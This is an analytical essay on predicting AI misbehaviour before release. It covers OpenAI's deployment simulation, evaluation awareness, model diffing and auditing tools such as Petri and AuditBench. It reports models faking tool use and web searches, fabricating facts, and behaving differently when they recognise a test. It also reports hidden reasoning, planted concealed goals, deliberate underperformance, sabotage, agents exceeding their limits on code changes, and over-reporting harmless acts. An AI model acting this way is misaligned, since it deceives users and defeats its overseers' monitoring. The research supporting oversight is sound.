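A developer whose chatbot is already in use has millions of prompts that people really sent. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now replays a sample of them through it, a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes up the prefix, and discard the rest.
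2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and report how far off the forecasts were.

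If $X$ is the candidate and $Y$ the current model, let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of behaviour $c$ when $X$ replies to prefixes from conversations with $Y$. The method assumes that

$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X)$$

where $r_c(X)$ is the rate once people are using $X$. This can fail if people write differently to the new model, or if the test environment differs from the live one.

Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from adjusting them to fit the result. But a grader that misses half of all cases will do so both before and after release, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader works well.

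### How OpenAI tested it

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders, which were also GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

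The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the live results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation was compared with two other methods of prediction. The first was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second simply assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

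### Did it beat the simpler forecasts?

Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had found no bad replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. This is a real weakness of a small set of hard prompts, but it also means that Challenging Prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction only three times.

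Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
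| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the guess of unchanged rates, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The test scored a forecast $p$ against the observed share of replies $\hat q$ with

$$-\big[\hat q \log p + (1-\hat q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

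averaged over the 20 categories, where a lower score is better. Common behaviours count for most under this rule. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools and lost slightly more on fabricated facts, and its failure on calculator hacking pushed the average further in favour of the simple guess. An earlier version of the analysis had looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20), partly because somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found and reported the mistake themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the success with direction but leaves out this failure, which matters more to anyone deciding whether the simulation is worth running.

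The team stresses that the simulation did better in the categories that matter most, those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than the simple guess in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple guess because it selects the cases where assuming no change is wrong. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, only which ones the simulation predicts will change. By the published figures, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's live rate in eight categories. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three: harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

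Some of the error comes from biases in the simulation. It put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 when the live rate was 56.0, so a forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 indicated almost no change. Comparing the two models' simulated rates removes some of this bias, and the test of direction used this comparison. Developers could also scale the old model's live rate by the simulated change. For harassment, this would have given a forecast of about 54, much closer to the real 63.4, but the average improvement across the nine categories with published figures would have been small.

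OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and live rates. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a guess that rates would not change, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for each. Without calculator hacking, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.88, so the simulation does add information when nothing goes badly wrong.

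It also predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcome. Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline. The team converted its scores into live rates by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

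### Calculator hacking, found and then underestimated

Calculator hacking is the best evidence both for and against the method. GPT-5.1 learned to open its browser tool, do arithmetic with it, and behave as though it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. They found the behaviour when they audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so they conclude that they would have found it before release.

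That is encouraging, since nobody had written a test for the fault and it didn't have to appear in the old conversations. But the result covers only one fairly common fault, which the team already knew about when they ran the audit, and they call the evidence limited themselves.

Even after OpenAI began tracking calculator hacking, the simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21, the gap mentioned in the first section. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about a sixth of GPT-5.2's live rate, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. At the real rate, 700,000 conversations would contain roughly 250 cases, far too many for chance to explain the gap. A developer who trusted the forecast would have believed that the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse.

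To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own live conversations. This lets them split the error in two:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}$$

The first factor on the right compares live replies with simulated ones from the same model in the same kind of conversation, so it measures how unrealistic the test environment is. The second compares simulated replies to new and old conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what users write. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

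If the replay environment had matched the live system perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The team suspects the cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live system's, and says it has since fixed this. That explanation is plausible for a fault that involves a tool, but another blind forecast is needed to test the fix.

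The smaller error, from changes in what users write, might shrink if developers drew their prefixes from only the most recent weeks. Removing personal details from old conversations can introduce another error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, suggests that this step may have caused false alarms about fabricated facts. If a reply mentions a removed detail, that detail could easily look fabricated.

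### Replaying work that uses tools

An ordinary chat is easy to replay because it consists almost entirely of text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers, and each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. Rebuilding that state exactly is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

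Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. The model playing the tools had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a real result when the candidate made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
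- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A GPT-5.4-based judge checked the realism by comparing a real ending with a simulated one for the same task and picking which was real. Without the extra help, it mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

However, the judge and the tool simulator were based on the same model and may share blind spots. A simulation can also look real but give the wrong misalignment rates. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4 was a more direct check. It gave rates that OpenAI describes as "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

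OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. It was more inclined to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was low severity. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, 0.01% of each model's sessions reached level 3 and none reached level 4.

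OpenAI also tested whether the monitor that rated these sessions could detect a kind of misbehaviour missing from its instructions. The researchers took examples that people had already labelled, deleted the relevant category from the instructions, and ran the monitor again. It rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions at levels 3 and 4, so they would have missed most of these cases. This test is a better guide to how well the audit detects unexpected misbehaviour than the search for calculator hacking, although it covers coding sessions and not ordinary chats.

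### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil a test even if the prompts and graders are good. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p_1$ when it recognises a test and $p_0$ when it doesn't, and it believes that a share $a$ of its conversations are tests. Its overall rate is

$$a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0$$

A hypothetical model misbehaves in $p_1 = 0.2\%$ of the conversations it classifies as tests and $p_0 = 4\%$ of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 95% of test prompts and 5% of live conversations as tests, it misbehaves in 0.39% of test prompts and 3.8% of live conversations, nearly ten times the test rate.

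Models' ability to recognise tests has already made some results harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against deception. Covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but OpenAI warned that the models' better recognition of tests might have affected the figures. By March 2026, OpenAI stated that such awareness had influenced the results of alignment tests.

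Replaying real conversations ought to help, because they look like real conversations. The team measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Live use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, shown the conversation, classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
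| The model reasons about how it is being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The difference from traditional tests is very large. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The live conversations it misclassified tended to involve people doing homework or trying out the model for fun.

The 26.8% figure is less general than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one of the 15 tests for scheming, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. The model stated that it was being tested in 43.7% of that test's samples, which made up more than half of all samples across the 15 tests. It never said this in eight of the other tests.

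The comparison also favoured the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies in each prefix were in its own style. In a real forecast, the candidate continues another model's conversation, and a capable candidate might notice. The team could check this by running the same three measures on a candidate with its predecessor's prefixes.

This problem is more pressing with newer models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that the testing company Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. The news site Transformer reports that in its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refers much more often to being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so its true rate of awareness may be even higher.

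OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The natural explanation is that Astra behaves better, and other tests in the card suggest the same. But OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests, and it found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour they no longer recognised.

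This problem affects a verbal habit such as mentioning goblins less, because a model has little reason to suppress it during a test. Realistic prompts still matter, because a model has few chances to use a playful metaphor when answering an exam question.

### A version for outsiders

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour in those replies with the models' rates in deployment.

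Replaying conversations two or three years old predicted live rates better than one might expect, although still not very well. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. For the misalignment categories, the mean error was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't, as outsiders usually can't. Williams and colleagues report lower figures, 2.5 and 3.1, because they covered only three of the models. Hiding the reasoning made little difference on average, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know how sure the model really was.

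Across all tracked categories, estimates from WildChat had a mean error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use them to decide what to investigate, but not to rank two similar models with any confidence.

The estimates were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking and false claims of having finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 above, because these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories and would have pulled the mean far higher. A few very large errors could explain the difference if one figure is an ordinary average and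 the other gives extreme values less weight. WildChat's conversations offer few chances for this kind of misbehaviour. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Replaying the old conversations through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often as it occurred in live use. The prompts were written to much older models, so the behaviour must have come from GPT-5.1 and its setup. Testers can therefore find some new faults without conversations from the new model's users.

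The researchers also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for much more serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when more is at stake, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores mostly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models when judging. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias.

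### What the replay leaves out

The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversations in the sample. Apart from the separate Codex experiment, OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it train on their data. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from business accounts, the API, Codex and its own employees. A fault that appears mainly when people upload spreadsheets would therefore not show up. A fault that depends on a feature the old model didn't have would not show up either, because no old conversation could include that feature.

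The candidate also writes only one reply per conversation. This may not matter for most of the 20 categories, since early experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts. It would matter for a theme that becomes more likely each time it appears in a conversation. In the earlier invented example, such a theme appears in about 28% of thirtieth turns. A replay would find it in only 2%, because the first 29 turns would come from the candidate's predecessor, which lacked this tendency.

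Rare faults are a further problem. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated how common a fault could be and still escape. They assumed that the audit would notice anything with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten unknown kinds of fault. To keep the overall chance of a miss below 5%, each kind must then have no more than a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten cases:

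$$P(\text{fewer than 10 cases in } 700{,}000) \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

This holds for rates above about 2.9 per 100,000 (0.003%), the rate at which one would expect 20 cases. The sample is usually smaller before release. With 200,000 replayed conversations, one would expect 20 cases only if the rate were at least 0.01%.

OpenAI also gives a lower figure, saying the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 would contain one such case on average and none 37% of the time, so the developer could hardly estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Deliberately oversampling risky prompts, or extrapolating from near misses as Jones and colleagues do, might detect rarer faults. The claim that the audit notices every fault with ten cases is also an assumption, and the results from GPT-5.5's monitor give some reason to doubt it.

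Everyone who wrote the paper works at OpenAI, the graders are OpenAI models, and the conversations are private. The public registration, the reported corrections and the failed main hypothesis make the work more credible than most companies' accounts of their own testing, but outsiders still can't check the live rates.

### Would it have caught the goblins?

Replaying real conversations as OpenAI did probably wouldn't have caught the "goblin" habit. The conversations in the study cover GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the models in which the habit grew. OpenAI had measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" in November 2025, but the researchers list calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they know of from that period. This is consistent with their definition of misalignment, which doesn't include a goblin in a metaphor. None of the study's 20 categories concerns style, and OpenAI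 says the audit looked only for misaligned behaviour.

Adding a grader for odd style might not have helped either. Each grader reads one conversation and labels its last reply, so, like a human reviewer, it would see only one harmless mention of a goblin.

The simulated replies would very likely have contained the evidence. Suppose that the old model mentioned goblins in 11 of 200,000 replies (an invented figure), or 5.5 per 100,000, and the new one in 175% more, or about 30. The difference of 19 is about three times its standard error of $\sqrt{11+30} \approx 6.4$, so it is hard to attribute to chance. A program that counted the word could therefore have detected the rise even from such a low starting rate.

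The rise in goblin mentions should have been even easier to detect in GPT-5.4. If the replay kept each user's personality setting, about 5,000 of 200,000 replies would have used the Nerdy personality, under which mentions rose about fortyfold. The replay would probably have undercounted mentions in long chats, because the old model's earlier replies contained few goblins for the new model to pick up on, but not by enough to hide a rise this large.

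Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI was already running simulations on ChatGPT conversations and employees' Codex sessions, and it knew about the goblins by then. The results it published from these simulations concern disallowed content, deception and misbehaving coding agents, while employees noticed the goblins by using the model.

Somebody would have had to choose the word "goblin" before a word counter could track it. In November 2025, that depended on one safety researcher who had happened to notice the word. To find such a word without a tip, a developer has to compare everything the two models write.

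## Searching for faults that nobody has named

A habit that is harmless in any single reply can still be detected by counting across many replies. In an invented example, the word "goblin" appears in 10 of every 100,000 replies from an old model and 27.5 of every 100,000 from its successor. The rates are made up, but the 175% rise is the one OpenAI measured after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reply containing the word is 2.75 times as likely to have come from the new model as from the old one. The word is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote the reply, and it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong with the reply.

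Even an open-ended grader, like the one Sheahan and Carroll used to compare 15 models, judges each reply separately. Graders are more useful for finding such habits if they record what each reply contains and postpone judgement until somebody has compared the totals for both models.

### Counting every word

The simplest comparison needs no grader. The developer gives both models the same prompts, counts the replies that contain each word, and lists the words whose counts changed. Counting replies instead of mentions means that a fairy tale containing the word "goblin" 40 times counts only once.

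If a rare word appears in $a$ replies from the old model and $b$ from the new one, out of equal numbers, the size of the change in standard errors is about

$$z = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

With 100,000 replies from each model, the invented goblins give

$$z = \frac{27.5-10}{\sqrt{27.5+10}} \approx 2.9$$

If nothing had changed, about one word in 235 would still show a difference this large by chance. That makes the result convincing if somebody chose the word in advance. But a developer who checks 50,000 words could expect up to 210 false alarms, and would have to tell "goblin" apart from them.

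The usual correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, each of 50,000 words can have only a one in a million chance of causing one, which raises the required $z$ to 4.9. Because $z$ grows with the square root of the number of replies, an even chance of detecting the change requires

$$100{,}000 \times \left(\frac{4.89}{2.86}\right)^2 \approx 290{,}000$$

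replies from each model. An 80% chance requires about 400,000. The table gives the number needed for an even chance in other searches, assuming the same rise from 10 to 27.5 per 100,000.

| What the developer checks | Number of tests | $z$ needed | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word chosen in advance | 1 | 2.0 | 47,000 |
| 500 themes | 500 | 3.9 | 185,000 |
| 50,000 words | 50,000 | 4.9 | 290,000 |
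| Every two-word phrase made from those words | 2.5 billion | 6.7 | 550,000 |

Searching the whole vocabulary takes only about six times as many replies as checking one word, so a large developer can easily do it.

The formula assumes that replies are independent, which isn't true if a few users supplied many near-identical prompts. To check this, the developer can have the old model answer every prompt twice and compare the two sets of replies. Any word that passes the test is a false alarm, and the number of false alarms shows how far to trust the real list.

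Word counts can miss a habit that a model expresses in different words. Claude might tell one user to get some rest and another to log off for the night. Grouping related words helps a great deal if somebody thinks of the right group. If six creature words each rose from 10 to 27.5 in 100,000 replies, and no reply contained two of them, the number of replies containing any of the six would rise from 60 to 165 in 100,000, and $z$ would be 7.0.

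### Having a model describe the differences

A language model can suggest the groups. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a procedure that uses only the two models' replies, so outsiders can run it on commercial products:

1. Collect replies from both models to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.
2. Have a language model read each pair of replies and describe how they differ.
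3. Group similar descriptions, and have the model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model uses more tables.
4. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge decides whether the described behaviour is stronger in one model's reply, and if so whose.

A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed changes that Google had not documented. The newer version was less conversational and more structured. A direct count of replies confirmed that the share with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

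The team also tried the procedure on models with known faults. When they compared a small Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the procedure correctly reported that the copy gave harmful advice. The judge saw this difference in only 3.4% of reply pairs, but in those pairs it always identified the right model. The procedure failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. It correctly reported that the model's replies were shorter and less detailed, but it missed the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model a reason to reveal the assumption, and a later check found that the model never stated it in these replies.

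A sample of 1,000 prompts is also too small to detect a rare word reliably. If "goblin" appears 27.5 times per 100,000 replies, there is a 76% chance that none of the new model's 1,000 replies contains it. Counting words in hundreds of thousands of replies takes little compute, while having a model read every pair of replies takes much more. A developer could count words in the full set and have a model describe only the replies containing words whose frequency changed.

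### Most differences are harmless

Most of what these searches find will be intended or trivial. If Gemini's figures for tables come from 1,000 replies per version, the $z$ for tables is about 11, almost four times the $z$ for the invented goblins in 100,000 replies. Tables also became 20 times as common, compared with less than three times for goblins. Tables would therefore rank well above goblins whether the developer sorted by statistical significance or by relative change.

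More data won't fix this, because the correction for testing 50,000 words only guards against chance differences. A change in tone or in the use of tables is real, and with enough replies even a tiny real change becomes statistically significant. One broad change can also affect thousands of words. Replies from the Qwen model trained on financial advice averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, so almost any word would appear in fewer of them. The developer would have to compare replies of similar length, or count how often each word appears per thousand words of text.

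This is a good reason not to delay a release merely because the list of changed words is long, but the list can still be useful. If 2,000 words remained after the correction and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the job would take about 33 hours. The reviewer could dismiss many of them in groups, such as words that appear in table headings.

The range of subjects in which a word has become more common can help explain the increase. If "goblin" appears more often in answers about tax, ovens and computer code, the prompts are unlikely to be the reason. An increase in "deductible" only in answers about insurance and tax probably means that the new model explains those subjects differently.

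### Agents that look for trouble

Comparing replies to ordinary prompts cannot reveal a behaviour that those prompts never trigger, such as the Gemma model's assumption about its users. An auditing agent writes its own prompts and adjusts them based on the results.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short brief that describes a scenario and what to look for. An auditor model then writes the system prompt, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. If one line of questioning fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

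Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as the auditor, which produced 555 transcripts for each tested model. Some transcripts showed deception or the undermining of human oversight. Some also showed models, acting as agents inside fictional organisations, trying to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean, as wrongdoing. Few people would have put that fault on a list.

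Petri still depends heavily on what researchers think to ask. Anthropic found that current models aren't especially good at inventing scenarios from scratch, and that detailed instructions work best. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes them harder for a model to recognise as tests. Petri's blind spots matter because Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

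A rare verbal habit is probably one of them. Suppose that each of the 555 transcripts contained 20 replies, and that the tested model mentioned goblins in 27.5 of every 100,000 replies, an invented rate. About three of the 11,100 replies would then mention a goblin, and the judge would have little reason to object to any of the three.

The judge can also raise false alarms. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes marked transcripts as misaligned against their instructions, apparently because the transcripts contained something else worth reporting. Adding scales for such things, including one for disappointing behaviour, sometimes helped. Anthropic also warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since many of the scenarios aren't designed to bring out the behaviour that a given scale measures.

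Bloom, another Anthropic tool, requires the researcher to name a behaviour first. It generates scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, runs them, and has a judge score the results. Anthropic then calculates the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. In a test with ten quirks that researchers gave Claude through system prompts, Bloom distinguished the quirky version from ordinary Claude in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, and a manual review showed that this was because ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often.

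Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains its agents by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page on a mathematics educator's website, carries the lab's summary, which describes the method as giving a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour occurs. A standard inequality shows how a search can yield such a bound. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary prompts, $Q$ the distribution of prompts the agent writes, and $s(x)$ the average score, between 0 and 1, of replies to prompt $x$. Then

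$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[s(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log s(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how unusual the agent's prompts are. If these prompts always bring out the behaviour, $\log s(x)$ is zero, and a divergence of 9.2 means that the behaviour's average score over ordinary prompts is at least $e^{-9.2}$, or about one in 10,000. The average could be much higher, because the agent may have missed other prompts that work.

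All this requires a description of the behaviour, so the agent could have measured the goblin habit only after somebody had noticed it. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a different approach, "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of question, instead of single prompts, that reliably bring out faults in a model's character. A category such as playful questions about housework is more informative than one strange prompt, because a developer can write new examples and measure how often the fault appears. The search still needs some standard of good character, which the goblin habit might not violate.

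### Tests with planted quirks

To find out how much an auditing agent misses, researchers need models with known faults. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and a person or agent who doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it.

In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, such as recipes that include chocolate even where it is inappropriate. The model learned to act on these beliefs and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal.

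An AI investigator did much worse. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the agents probably often made the same mistakes, or the pooling step failed to pick out the right answer.

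Another agent in the project held hundreds of conversations in parallel and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted quirks. It also found the "spiritual bliss" conversations in Claude Opus 4, which nobody had planted, so this kind of search can reveal a real fixation. But it produced many suspicious transcripts that needed human review.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 quirks, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each quirk and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, always had a chat interface and, in most conditions, one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

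| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling, which makes the model continue a reply that another model has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion, which makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

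Extra information could make the investigator worse at finding faults. When researchers steered the target model towards honesty by altering its activations, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The Petri transcripts helped with some quirks and hurt with others. They raised the number of runs in which the investigator identified undue deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number for a quirk about animal welfare from 60 to 37.

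One quirk, quite similar to a verbal fixation, made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator misclassified it as sycophancy, a familiar kind of misbehaviour, and missed the quirk.

Success also depended heavily on how the quirk got into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned their quirks from example conversations, which is closer to ordinary training than the invented documents used for the easiest. The figures for the hardest models may still be too pessimistic for an accidental habit, because nobody would have trained the model to deny it. But quirks that researchers instil through narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from a large and varied training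 run.

### False alarms

The AuditBench score does not count wrong guesses. Each run returned ten guesses, and with chat alone, 35.5% of runs included a correct one. If each successful run contained just one correct guess, about 96% of all guesses were wrong. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may have described real quirks left over from the original Llama model. An investigator examining a new commercial model would also return ten guesses, whether or not the model had a hidden fault, and somebody would have to test them all.

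Other games included models with no hidden fault. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. If they gave a verdict on every model, they must have wrongly flagged at least two of the three that had no hidden fault.

A blind test at Anthropic went better. It included three models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it, and two harmless ones. Anthropic reports that a human auditor with AI tools put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the others. The harmless models also showed some warning signs, which a real audit would have had to follow up. The automated agent working alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models.

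### Comparing what is inside the models

A behaviour that never appears in a model's replies during testing may still leave traces in the model's computation. A developer with access to the weights can look for these traces without first finding a prompt that triggers the fault, as with the scan for under-trained tokens.

One approach uses sparse features, the kind of model component that Anthropic's researchers amplified to make Golden Gate Claude. In AuditBench, an investigator that could only chat with the model found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When it could also see which features were active, some of which related to AI governance, it found the bias in 8 runs. With automated prefilling, it found the bias in 15 of 16. Across the whole benchmark, the features helped little.

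Separately trained sets of features are hard to compare because the same concept may be represented differently in each. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one shared set for both models. If $x^{\text{old}}$ and $x^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' activations on the same text, it finds features such that

$$x^{\text{old}} \approx b^{\text{old}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} \approx b^{\text{new}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}}$$

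Each feature has one strength, $f_i$, but a separate direction in each model. If the direction has almost no length in the old model and is long in the new one, the feature is exclusive to the new model, and a researcher can read the passages where it is active. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, which is useful because new releases often change the architecture. The paper also notes that Anthropic compared model internals to track how evaluation awareness developed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

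A search for features found in only one model would probably miss the goblins, because the older models could already write about goblins when asked. The newer models did so more often. To find this change, a developer would have to compare how often each shared feature is active over the same prompts. Like a comparison of word frequencies, this would produce a long list of mostly harmless changes.

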